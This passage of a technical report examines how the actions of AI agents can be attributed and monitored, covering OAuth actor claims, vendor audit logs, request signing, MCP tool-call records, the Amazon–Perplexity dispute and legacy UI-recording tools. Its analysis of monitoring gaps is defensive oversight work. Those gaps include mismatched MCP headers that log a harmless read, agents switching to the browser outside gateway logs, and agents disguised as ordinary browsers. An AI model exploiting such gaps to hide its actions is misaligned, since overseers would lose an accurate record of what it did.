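The entries in a token are called claims. In simplified form, the new token might contain these:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "change-credit-limit",
  "sub": "employee",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
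}
```

The first two claims restrict the token to one application and one kind of access. A token also normally expires, and one in the standard's examples lasts only a minute. The top-level "sub" (subject) claim identifies the employee, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. The database can now log both names if its developers wrote the logging call to include them.

Much of this is optional, however. If the agent leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only the employee. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server may issue a token that doesn't identify both parties. A company can therefore use token exchange for all its agents and still have only employees' names in its logs.

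The standard also covers agents that pass work to other agents. If the office agent hands the database work to a specialised agent, the new token's "act" claim identifies the specialised agent, and a second "act" claim inside the first identifies the office agent. Applications must ignore the inner claim when deciding whether to allow a request, but an investigator can use it to trace the work back to the employee. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking such a chain over several exchanges. If one server dropped the office agent from the chain, the database would have no obvious way to detect the omission.

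An "act" claim doesn't establish that the actor is an AI agent, either. In one of the standard's examples, the actor is an administrator. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format that would include the type of actor. It also separates the actor from the OAuth client, the registered program that requested the token. Thousands of customers might use the same registered agent product, so the finance department could learn from the client's identifier which product changed the limit, but not which of the company's agents did. Both documents are drafts, and an application that follows only the published standard may not be able to interpret the extra information.

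### What Microsoft, GitHub and AWS record

Microsoft gives agents identities in Entra, its sign-in and directory service, but logs their activity under existing categories. An agent identity's activity appears as that of a service principal, the directory's entry for a program. If the agent has a user account, its activity appears as a user event. An investigator has to check the agentType property to find out that an agent was involved, though sign-in logs also have an "is Agent" filter.

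Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that customers' existing monitoring rules and alerts don't recognise the new agentType values, so a company could have the right data and still overlook its agents. Entra's logs cover sign-ins and changes to the directory, but not the change to the credit limit, which happens inside the customer database. They could show that the agent signed in at two o'clock, but unless the database also logged the agent's identity, the finance department would have to compare times to connect the sign-in with the new limit.

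GitHub's audit log records more of the attribution in a single entry. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an entry for an agent's action has the operation, a field called actor_is_agent and the person who initiated the action. If the action came from an agent session, the entry also has the session's identifier, so an investigator can find that run. A similar entry in the customer database would fill both the actor and person rows of the table in section 1. The documentation tells administrators to find these entries by filtering for Copilot, GitHub's own assistant. GitHub may not mark another company's agent that uses an employee's browser session, because GitHub would receive only the employee's cookie.

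Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, records who acted and for whom in several fields of CloudTrail, its log of activity in customers' accounts. An example in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* has an "onBehalfOf" field containing a user's identifier. AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) describes another field, "invokedByDelegate", for outside companies that have temporary access to a customer's account. It contains the outside company's account number, which helps identify whom to contact but doesn't show whether a person or an agent there did the work.

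CloudTrail also marks requests that come through the AWS MCP Server, which lets agents use AWS through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. In an AWS workshop, participants ask an agent to search the log for this marker, CalledViaAWSMCP, and then consider an access rule that allows deletions only when they don't come through the server. If an agent connects with OAuth, AWS also logs the client's identifier when the user authorises access, and later calls carry a reference to the same sign-in session. The marker identifies the route a request took, so there would be no reason for it to appear if the agent ran ordinary AWS commands with the employee's credentials.

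### Signals that don't need a token

An application can sometimes detect an agent that uses the person's credentials. The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website. Any program can send any string, so the string shows only what the program's developer or user chose to declare.

Signed web requests are harder to fake. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated programs to sign their requests. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a standard address. The agent signs each request with the private key and can add a header, Signature-Agent, that the server uses to find the public key and check the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which became a working-group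 draft on 1 September 2026 and isn't yet a standard. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (IETF, 2026), defines a file in which operators can describe their agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate.

A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request had access to the private key. It doesn't identify the employee, but the cookie in the same request would, so the application could get both names from the request. The operator writes the description of the agent's purpose, and the signature doesn't prove that it's true. A request without a signature could come from a person, or from an agent whose developer hasn't adopted the method. Signing is harder for agents that run on people's own computers. If the developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser, someone could extract it and sign other traffic, so the developer would need separate keys or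 a signing service.

WebMCP, a draft specification for letting web pages offer tools to agents in the browser, includes a way to mark form submissions made by agents. A developer can add a description to an ordinary form so that an agent can use it as a tool. When the agent submits the form this way, the browser sets a flag called agentInvoked on the submission, which the page's code can read. The flag shows that the browser attributed the submission to an agent, but anyone who controls the browser could change it. The database can log the flag only if the page's code sends it to the server. An agent that filled in the form by clicking and typing might never set the flag.

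Browsers also label individual events as trusted or untrusted. A click is trusted if the browser generated it, as it does when someone presses a mouse button, and untrusted if a script on the page generated it. An untrusted click shows that software was involved, but ordinary extensions such as password managers can produce untrusted events too. Agents that control the browser through its debugging interface can produce trusted clicks, so a trusted click doesn't prove that a person made it.

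Windows similarly marks keystrokes and mouse input as "injected" when they come from a program instead of a device. Monitoring software on the computer can read this flag, but the customer database's server doesn't receive it. Input from dictation and text-expansion programs can also carry the flag. If the flag is missing, the agent may still have filled in the credit limit through the accessibility interface, which can set a field's value without keystrokes. It could also have used hardware that imitates a keyboard.

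Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most did not disclose by default, either to users or to third parties, that they were AI. The sample included 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. The index describes products as of the end of 2025 and relies on public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers didn't test what the agents sent to websites, so an agent could identify itself in a way its developer hadn't documented.

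Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each agent. They also found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, most often in the categories that covered safety and how agents interact with other systems. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies provided substantive comments. The finding therefore supports the claim that disclosure wasn't standard practice better than it supports an exact count of the agents that concealed themselves.

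### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most prominent dispute over an undeclared agent concerns the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

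Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep customers from using an assistant that doesn't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

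Much of the case depended on which computer performed each step. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots in the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then makes the requests to Amazon. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant did far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

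On 9 March 2026, a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customers had given theirs, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the person accessing Amazon was the customer, who used the Assistant as a tool.

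On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported Amazon's petition, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, as quoted in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so the lawsuit can continue in the district court.

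The court's answer matches what Amazon's log would contain, because a request with a customer's cookie carries the customer's identity. But it settles only who accessed the site under one law, while an investigator may also need to know whether the customer or the Assistant chose a particular product. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges expressly left other questions open, including whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts. The judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, but it would then have to enforce the rule against them.

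### Should agents have to identify themselves?

One reason to require identification is to attribute mistakes correctly. If the agent misreads 12,500 as 15,000 while using the employee's session, the database's log attributes the mistake to the employee, who may struggle to show otherwise without access to the agent trace. Identification would also let the database company respond to a fault by holding one agent's changes for approval instead of locking employees' accounts. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents for similar reasons, and the findings of Staufer and colleagues suggest that developers won't consistently provide them voluntarily.

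Even if agents were required to mark their actions, an unmarked action wouldn't prove that a person took it. An attacker or someone running a downloadable agent could ignore the requirement. That matters a great deal for detecting fraud but less for investigating ordinary errors, where neither the employee nor the agent's developer was trying to deceive anyone.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A signature or detailed identifier on every request could help websites recognise the same person's agent across visits, or reveal which assistant someone uses. Token exchange raises a similar problem, so Jones and colleagues tell companies to put only the necessary data in a token. They also allow for an anonymous or pseudonymous user. A website could likewise learn that a visitor is an agent without learning the name of the person it acts for. But many sites where agents do consequential work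 already require people to sign in, so anonymity would offer little protection there.

Users' freedom to choose their tools is harder to protect, because a website that can identify an agent can also block it. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which EFF says doesn't compare products across different sites. EFF's filing concerns hacking law, but several of its arguments also apply to requiring agents to identify themselves. EFF warns that giving websites control over access tools could let them forbid password managers and screen readers. A broad rule that required people to declare any automated input could also force some of them to reveal that they depend on assistive technology.

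Some research depends on websites not detecting that a visitor is automated. EFF cites a study in which researchers used browser automation to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts. Guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. If the researchers had been required to label their enquiries as automated, hosts or Airbnb could have treated them differently, and the result would have been weak evidence of how real guests fared.

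These objections are much weaker inside a company. The employer already controls the customer database and the agent's access to it, so it can require a token that names both the agent and the person without giving an outside website a way to block anyone. It also needs to know who or what changed a customer's credit limit. On the public web, a general requirement is harder to justify unless it comes with limits on what websites may do with the information. Without those limits, it would give Amazon the information that Perplexity refused to provide, and Amazon could use it to block the Assistant.

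## What does a scripting interface show when an agent works through it?

When an agent uses a scripting interface, it sends the application a request containing its credentials, a named command and the values it chose, and the application replies. A program placed between the two can copy the request and the reply, so a monitor can see the action as the application defines it and doesn't have to infer it from clicks.

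Most current applications offer their scripting interface as a web API. The agent sends each request to an address that identifies a record, along with a word for the operation. GET reads a record, PATCH changes part of one and DELETE removes one. To change the credit limit, the agent might send PATCH to an address ending in /customers/4471, with a new limit of 15000 in the request body. The reply begins with a status code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and 403 means the server refused it. A code of 202 means only that the server has accepted the request and may finish it later. If large increases need a manager's approval, the database could return 202 on Tuesday and leave the limit at 10,000 until Friday. A monitor that treated every code beginning with 2 as a completed change would record the wrong limit for those three days.

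An agent makes calls to read data as well as to change it. If the agent looked through forty other customers' accounts one at a time, it would send forty GET requests, and the program between the agent and the database would have a copy of each, even if the database's event log recorded only changes. But a search could return the same forty accounts in one reply. A monitor that kept only the requests, perhaps to protect customers' data, would then have the search term but not the list of accounts.

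### The credit limit as a tool call

Many agents reach applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers agents a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of the arguments it accepts. The language model chooses a tool, and the server does the work by querying a database or calling a web API. If the customer database had a tool for changing limits, the agent's request might look like this, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) with some routine fields left out:

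```
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_credit_limit",
    "arguments": { "account": "4471", "new_limit": 15000 }
  }
}
```

The server might reply:

```
{
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Credit limit updated." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The copy contains the operation, the account and the new limit, and the program that makes the copy can add the time. The old limit is missing because the server doesn't need it to carry out the command. The tool's developer could fix this by including the old limit in the reply. MCP lets developers publish an output schema, which defines the fields a tool returns and which the server must then follow. With fields for the old limit, the new limit and the status, the reply would be nearly as informative as the detailed log entry in section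 2. But the schema is optional, and without one a monitor may have to interpret a sentence like "Credit limit updated."

The developer decides what counts as an error, so the isError field is weaker evidence than it looks. If the database refuses 15,000 because it exceeds the employee's authority, the tool should set isError to true and explain the problem so that the model can correct its request. If the database holds the change for approval, the tool might return "Submitted" with isError set to false. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces an error in another format without an isError field, so a monitor that searches only for isError would miss it.

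One action can also take several calls. If the server needs a reason for the increase, it can return a reply marked "input_required", and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer under a new identifier. The software must also resend a request under a new identifier if the connection fails before the reply is complete, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which describes the July 2026 version. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server should stop work on the first request as soon as practical, but it may already have finished. Setting the limit to 15,000 twice does no harm, but sending the email twice would give the customer two messages, and the copied calls wouldn't show whether the first email had been sent.

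A program between the agent and the MCP server records the request for set_credit_limit, but not the requests that the server then makes to the database. For that one call, the server might read the account, change the limit and add a note to the customer's file. Servers could once use MCP to send log messages back to the agent's software, but the July 2026 version deprecated this and directed developers to the server's own error output or to OpenTelemetry, the common format for monitoring data. In an example from the Model Context Protocol project's guide for Python developers, the agent's side receives only a tool's return value, while the log line stays on the server. If the server logged "previous limit 10,000" this way, whoever runs the server could see that figure, but the program in between would not receive it.

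### What gateways and tracing systems keep

A company with many agents may send their calls through a gateway, a shared program that checks and routes them. Under earlier versions of MCP, a gateway had to read the whole body of a request to find out which tool the agent was calling. The July 2026 version requires the agent's software to copy the method and the tool's name into headers, the short labelled lines at the start of a web request. A gateway that reads only those headers would record that an agent called set_credit_limit, but not the account or the 15,000. A tool's developer can also have individual arguments copied into headers, but shouldn't do this with personal data, because every intermediary on the route could then read it.

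The copy in the header may differ from the body. Faulty or malicious software could put get_customer in the header and set_credit_limit in the body. The gateway would then log a harmless read while the server changed the credit limit. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers therefore requires servers to compare them with the body and reject requests that don't match. It also advises gateways that enforce rules based on headers to reject requests that use older versions of the protocol, because older servers may not make the comparison.

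The July version also removed sessions. Previously, the agent's software and the server began by exchanging introductory messages, and the server could issue an identifier that later requests carried. Each request is now independent. The agent's software should include its name and version every time, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that every request also carries the credentials. A single captured request can therefore reveal more about its origin than before, but a monitor no longer has a session identifier for grouping requests.

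Servers that keep state between calls now return a handle, a string that the agent passes back later. Suppose the customer database let agents prepare several changes and then save them together. The agent would receive a handle such as "batch-82", use it when adding the new limit, and then call save_batch with "batch-82" as the only argument. That last call would save the change but wouldn't include the customer or the new limit, so anyone investigating it would also need the earlier calls.

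OpenTelemetry has conventions for recording agents' tool calls. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and OpenTelemetry's *MCP* define fields that would cover the change of limit as follows:

| Field | Contents for the change of limit |
|---|---|
| mcp.method.name | tools/call |
| mcp.protocol.version | the version of MCP in use |
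| gen_ai.tool.call.id | an identifier for this call |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | account 4471, new limit 15000 |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | "Credit limit updated." |

The result field is for successful calls, so if the database refused the change, a monitor would have to look for the refusal elsewhere in the span. Other fields give the agent's name, identifier and version. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company's commentary on the conventions, argues that these fields suit a developer who wants to know which build of an agent failed, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. The objection is fair in the credit limit example, because a span with every field in the table filled in would still lack the employee's name.

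The conventions are also unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development" and tells makers of existing products not to switch to newer field definitions by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore describe the same kind of call with different fields, and a search for one set of fields would miss the other agent's calls. The official Python kit for MCP produces a span for every message without extra work by the tool's developer, but the company still needs somewhere to collect the spans. MCP also has a convention for passing a trace identifier with a request, which helps match records, as a later section explains.

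### Apple's plan to record ordinary use as commands

Even when complete, these copies leave out whatever a person or an agent does through the application's windows and menus. Apple's design from the early 1990s went further than any other in the literature on this problem. It was meant to make ordinary use of a Macintosh application visible as the same commands a script would send.

Apple called the commands Apple events. Each is a message with a command, such as Set Data, and a description of the object it applies to. AppleScript turns these messages into near-English statements and back. According to *History of Scripting Terms*, Apple staff and outside developers first formally defined levels of support at a programming retreat in California in May 1992. Apple's *Overview*, part of its guide to a framework called MacApp, describes three:

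- A scriptable application carries out Apple events that scripts send to it.
- A recordable application responds to a user's actions by sending Apple events to itself, and the operating system can record them.
- An attachable application lets users attach scripts to its data or objects and so change how it behaves.

Attachability could have helped preserve the old limit of 10,000. In applications built with MacApp, an attached script received an event before the application's own objects did, so a script attached to the customer's account could have read the old limit and saved it before passing the change on. But an attached script could also replace the application's normal behaviour, so the same command might do different things on two computers. A monitor would need to know which scripts were attached when the agent acted.

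To make an application recordable, Apple recommended "factoring" it, which means separating the code for the menus and windows from the code that does the work, and connecting the two with Apple events. When a user chooses New from the File menu of a factored application, four things happen:

1. The menu code identifies the command.
2. It sends the application a Create Element event, as a script would.
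3. If recording is on, the Apple Event Manager, a part of the operating system, sends a copy of the event to the recording program.
4. The application receives the event and creates the document.

In a factored customer database, pressing Save would send an event to set the credit limit of account 4471 to 15,000. An agent that clicked the button and an agent that ran a script would leave the same statement in the record. Apple's *About Recordable Applications* argues that factoring guarantees that scripts can do anything a user can do through the interface. Factoring also spares the developer from writing two pieces of code for one operation. For a monitor, the main benefit is accuracy. The application carries out the same event that it records, so the developer can't easily make the record wrong without making the action wrong too.

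An application can't always send an event before it acts. When a user drags a window, the final position isn't known until the drag ends, so the application moves the window first and then sends an event with that position. It marks the event "don't execute", and the operating system passes it only to the recording program. Apple suggested the same method for typing, and it also let developers build an entire application this way, with events that described actions but never performed them. As with the logging calls in section 2, the accuracy of these descriptions depends on the code that writes them. Developers could also mark an event to keep it out of recordings.

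### Which actions deserve an event

Apple's *Recordable Applications* advised that an application should generally send an event for any action that the Undo command could reverse. This test is practical because it separates changing data from viewing it. An application that recorded only what the test required would capture an agent's change to a customer's credit limit but, like many event logs, would miss the agent's searches, even if it opened forty other customers' accounts. The test also works badly for emails, which matter partly because nobody can undo them. Apple's broader wording, "any significant user action", would cover emails, and one of its worked examples is the Quit command, which Undo can't reverse either.

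The detailed rules called for simple, literal statements. If a user cuts a sentence and pastes it elsewhere, Apple's *Recording User Actions* specifies four events: select, cut, set the insertion point and paste. A single Move event would describe the effect more neatly, but it would become wrong if the user pasted the sentence again. Applications were also supposed to omit selections that the user did nothing with and avoid guessing the user's intention. They were supposed to record a selected word as "word 14", not as "the third bold word in paragraph 3", even if both were true.

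Apple wrote these rules so that a recorded script would work when run again, which sometimes conflicts with what a monitor needs. Applications were supposed to refer to the frontmost document as "document 1", so that the script would work on whatever document was in front next time. A finance department that found a change to "document 1" a few weeks later could not tell whose limit it was. Applications were also not supposed to record anything the user had selected before recording began, or any dialog box setting the user left unchanged. If the database's Save dialog had a box, ticked by default, for notifying the customer, the recording would contain the new limit but not the notification.

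Recording also covered only the local computer and started only when someone turned it on, so it would have captured nothing from an agent that had already finished. It was a tool for people who wanted to automate their work.

### What Familiar received from real applications

Paynter and Witten's program, Familiar, was a demanding test of this design because it had to rely on what the applications reported. In one trial, a user converted a set of pictures from one format to another by selecting each file, opening it in a second program, saving it in the new format and deleting the original. The recording also included some preparation and a moved window, but Familiar still picked out the six events that recurred in each round and predicted the next one. The commands were therefore enough for Familiar to follow a task across two applications.

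The most serious fault was that recordings didn't always match what the user had done. When a user formatted cells in Microsoft Excel, the recording contained extra commands. Netscape Navigator, then a popular web browser, didn't record clicks on links. If someone used these recordings to monitor an agent, Excel's would show changes the agent hadn't asked for, and Navigator's would omit pages it had reached by clicking links. Paynter and Witten think many of the problems in applications' support for AppleScript arose because developers assumed that people, not agents, would use the recordings. They attribute others to neglect of basic design principles. Both faults would also be easy to introduce if events described actions without performing them. A developer who tested a recording only by replaying it might not notice an extra formatting command.

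Excel's recordings could also be correct but hard to read. If a user entered a formula in cell B1 to add up cells A1 to A50, the recording gave the range by its position relative to B1, as "RC[-1]:R[49]C[-1]", even though Excel had a plainer way to write the formula.

As Section 1 described, events arrived after an application had overwritten the old data. Apple's style of interaction should have left time to read the old data, because a user first selects an object and then changes it, so a program could look up the old value when it received the selection. But the selection and change events reached Familiar almost together. Apple's rule about unused selections probably contributed, because an application that follows it holds back each selection until the user acts on it. An unreleased version of AppleScript let a program examine the application before and after each event, but a slow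 program could then force the application to stop and make the user wait.

AppleScript treated an agent's commands as the user's, which also caused errors in the work itself. The agent and the user shared one selection, one clipboard and one frontmost window. If the agent selected account 4471 and the user clicked on account 4472 a moment later, the agent's next command, to set the selected account's limit, would change the wrong customer's limit. A recording of that command would look the same as a recording of a correct one. Even without interference from the user, references could go wrong. In one text editor, bringing "document 2" to the front made it "document 1", so the same name in two lines of a record could refer to different documents.

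Recording changed how some applications behaved. Microsoft Word, for example, disabled the mouse while recording was on. The biggest practical limit was that few applications were recordable, since adding the feature cost money. Apple warned that factoring could lengthen development. In 2007, Apple's *Scriptable Applications* still explained the idea to developers, and its example of a recordable application was Apple's own file manager, the Finder.

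### Losses that remain in current interfaces

Web APIs and MCP avoid some of these faults. A call to set_credit_limit contains an account number instead of "document 1", and it doesn't depend on what the employee has selected. The server acts on the call itself, so nobody has to write a separate description that might be wrong.

Work done outside the scripting interface is as hard to see as it was for scripts on the Macintosh. Many web applications are factored in roughly Apple's sense, because pressing Save in the browser sends the server much the same request as an API call, so the application's maker could record both in the same terms. But a company's MCP gateway receives only the calls that agents send through it, so it doesn't log a change that an agent makes to the limit in a browser.

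An agent has a reason to switch interfaces when the one it is using lacks a function it needs. Suppose the database's tools can change a limit but can't upload the signed form that the company requires with each increase. The agent might open the database in a browser, upload the form and then return to the tools. The gateway's record would list the calls before and after the upload, with no sign that anything happened between them. Conversely, Apple observed that some applications offer functions through scripting that their windows and menus lack, so an investigator who knows only the screens may not realise what an agent could have done.

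A record shows side effects only if the developer includes them in the reply. Raising the customer's credit limit to 15,000 might release an order that the database had held back because the customer owed too much, and it might also send a message to the customer's sales representative. The reply "Credit limit updated" is true but leaves out both effects. An output schema lets software check that the reply has the required fields, but the reply would still pass because the schema has no field for released orders.

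A tool's name can also be misleading. A tool called preview_limit might save the new figure by mistake, and one called get_customer might update the date of last contact every time an agent uses it. According to a summary on the Model Context Protocol blog, MCP servers can add annotations that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect). The specification requires agents' software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A monitor should do the same, because developers can mislabel tools through carelessness as well as dishonesty.

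Two servers can both offer a tool called update_record, and even the servers' names for themselves may not be unique, so a gateway needs to add its own label for each server to keep its records clear. Saving each tool's definition alongside the calls also helps, because a server's tools can change. Otherwise, an investigator in December might interpret an October call to update_record using a description that the developer rewrote in November.

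### One call that changes 500 records

The difference between a call and its effects is greatest when the agent can send a program as an argument. One of the example tools in the MCP specification, execute_sql, accepts any command in SQL, the language that most databases use. Suppose the employee asks the agent to give the higher limit to every customer whose limit is now 10,000, and there are 500 of them. The agent can do it with a two-line script:

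```
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 15000
WHERE credit_limit = 10000;
```

The tool replies "500 rows updated," and the intermediary has only the call and that reply. The call includes the old limit this time, because the agent used it to choose the customers, but neither message includes any account numbers. Running the same condition again wouldn't identify the customers, since their limit is no longer 10,000. A search for limits of 15,000 would also return customers who already had that limit before the update.

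The script would leave no entry in the application's log if the only logging call were behind the credit-limit form, as in section 2. A logging call in the code that receives scripts might add one entry with the text of the script. Developers can also attach the logging to the database table with a trigger, a piece of code that runs whenever a row changes. That would produce 500 entries, each with an account and two figures. The table compares this best case with the intermediary's copy:

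| Question | Intermediary's copy | Log with an entry for each record |
|---|---|---|
| Did account 4471 change? | can't tell | yes, from 10,000 to 15,000 |
| How did the agent choose the customers? | by their limit of 10,000 | can't tell for certain |
| Was this one action or 500? | one | clear only if the entries share an identifier |
| Did someone later reverse a change? | can't tell | yes, if the reversal has its own entry |

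Suppose the agent had left out the second line of the script, in a database with 3,000 customers. The intermediary's copy would show the cause of the error, because the script would have no condition. But a large customer whose limit had been 80,000 would now have 15,000, and restoring the old figure would require the log, because the call doesn't contain it. A rule that warned the finance department when an agent made more than a hundred changes in an hour would count thousands of changes in the log but one at the gateway, so it would send a warning only if it were applied to the log.

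The intermediary's copy is much less useful if the script is already stored in the database. The agent might call a tool named run_script with "annual-review" as its only argument. The conditions and figures would then be in a file that somebody could edit the next day. If the script took its new limits from a spreadsheet, an investigator would also need the right version of the spreadsheet. The 500 log entries would be the same in either case.

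A company could avoid the problem by offering agents only set_credit_limit, which they would have to call 500 times, each time with one account and its new limit. Familiar worked this way. When a user asked it to repeat a file-sorting task 1,000 times, it ran the commands file by file, added each one to a history the user could read, and stopped after 135 rounds because the folder was empty. But 500 calls are slower than one script, and a failure halfway through could leave some customers with the new limit and others with the old one. An SQL update normally avoids this because databases complete it in full or not at all. A tool that accepted a list of accounts with their new limits, and returned the old limit and the outcome for each, would keep most of the script's speed. The intermediary would then have all 500 customers in one call, and the finance department could use the reply to restore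 any customer's old limit.

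## What can be recovered when an agent works through the screen?

An old accounting program may have no scripting interface and an event log too sparse to be useful, but an agent can still operate it by looking at the display, clicking and typing. Without help from the program's maker, a monitor with access to the same computer can record the agent's input events, the structured description of the screen in the accessibility tree or web page, and the pixels on the display. Each source contains a different part of an action, such as a change to a credit limit.

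### Clicks and keys

Operating systems let a monitoring program register a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever someone presses a key or mouse button. Castelli, Bergman and colleagues at IBM explained in *Layering Advanced User Interface Functionalities onto Existing Applications* (2005) that a basic recorder needs hooks for only four events: mouse button down, mouse button up, key down and key up. These hooks work the same way in every application.

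For the credit limit, the hooks would supply a click, Ctrl+A, five digits and another click. Even to identify a double click in such a record, a program has to compare the times and positions of the clicks with the computer's settings, and check what kind of element received them. Castelli and colleagues found that a double click on Windows 2000 sometimes produced four notifications and sometimes three. When they asked the system which window had received a click, it often returned a neighbouring one, so with two customers' accounts open, a monitor could have attributed the 15,000 to the wrong customer.

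The new limit may not appear among the keystrokes. If the agent copies 15,000 from a spreadsheet and pastes it into the form, the keyboard record contains only Ctrl+V.

Recorders can fill some of these gaps by adding context to each event. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder built to compare how sighted people, blind and low-vision people, and agents use Windows. It stores each click with the application, the window and the element under the cursor, and it labels keyboard shortcuts with their likely purpose, such as copying or pasting. To limit the amount of data, it samples mouse movements about twice a second and ignores key releases and drags shorter than six pixels. The researchers checked that they could still replay the recorded sessions accurately.

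Their recordings show how much the input can vary for the same work. Sixteen people each attempted the same 60 tasks. The sighted participants averaged 73 mouse and keyboard actions per task, while the screen-reader users averaged 179 keyboard actions and didn't use the mouse.

### What WOSIT reported

The accessibility tree identifies screen elements that a list of clicks does not name. *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced a set of computer tasks for testing agents, explains that an entry in the tree can also include the element's state and position. Windows, macOS and Linux supply the tree through different interfaces. WOSIT, a monitoring tool that Cheikes and Gertner built at MITRE, provided similar information before such interfaces were widespread.

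WOSIT worked on Unix computers with the X Window System, where applications usually load a shared library to manage their buttons, menus and text fields. MITRE substituted a modified copy of that library when the application started. The application ran as before, but WOSIT received a notice whenever a button, menu or text field changed. A sister tool, JOSIT, did the same for Java applications through Java's accessibility interface.

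Cheikes and Gertner published six lines of WOSIT's output from someone opening a file. This is the fifth:

```
list(select,"Select File","F_List",user,19,"tango2.view");
```

The table explains each field and gives a rough equivalent for the credit limit:

| Field | In this line | For the credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of element | list | text field |
| Event | select | set |
| Window | Select File | Account 4471 |
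| Element | F_List | Credit limit |
| Started by | user | user |
| Seconds since WOSIT started | 19 | 31 |
| Further details | tango2.view | 15000 |

WOSIT named windows and elements using the text on the screen where it could. Each name was unique within its window and stayed the same between runs unless the maker changed the layout. WOSIT measured time from its own start, so to match the line with an entry in the database's log, a monitor would also need to know when WOSIT started.

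The "user" field separates what someone did from how the application reacted. Suppose the agent selects "preferred customer" from a menu, and the form responds by changing the limit to 15,000. WOSIT should mark the menu choice "user" and the new limit "system". Without the field, a monitor might conclude that the agent had entered the new limit. But the field wouldn't distinguish the agent from the employee, because an agent that sends ordinary clicks and keystrokes would presumably also appear as "user".

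A second program turned these reports into commands by comparing them with patterns in an application model. In the OpenFile pattern from section 1, three of the four events come from the user. The other, the appearance of the file window, comes from the system and confirms that the application responded. The program could then combine commands into larger tasks, such as PrepareProject, which consists of OpenProject and four other commands.

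Real use can include events that are not in the pattern. In the published output, the user also scrolls through two lists and changes folder before choosing the file, so a program that required exactly four events in a row would not recognise the command. A pattern for changing a credit limit would also have to allow for an agent that scrolls down the form or corrects a typing error.

WOSIT could also report on request what was on the screen, such as which windows were open or what a text field contained. If a monitor queried the limit as the agent opened the account, it would get 10,000, which is missing from a report made after the change.

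### What the screen doesn't show

Cheikes and Gertner acknowledged that tools like WOSIT provide only a surface view. These tools can't read the database behind a form or interpret pictures that an application draws on a blank area called a canvas. In a military application, the canvas might contain a map with symbols for recent intelligence reports, but WOSIT would have only the pixels. If the customer database drew a chart of late payments this way, the monitor could detect the canvas, but not that the customer had missed three payments.

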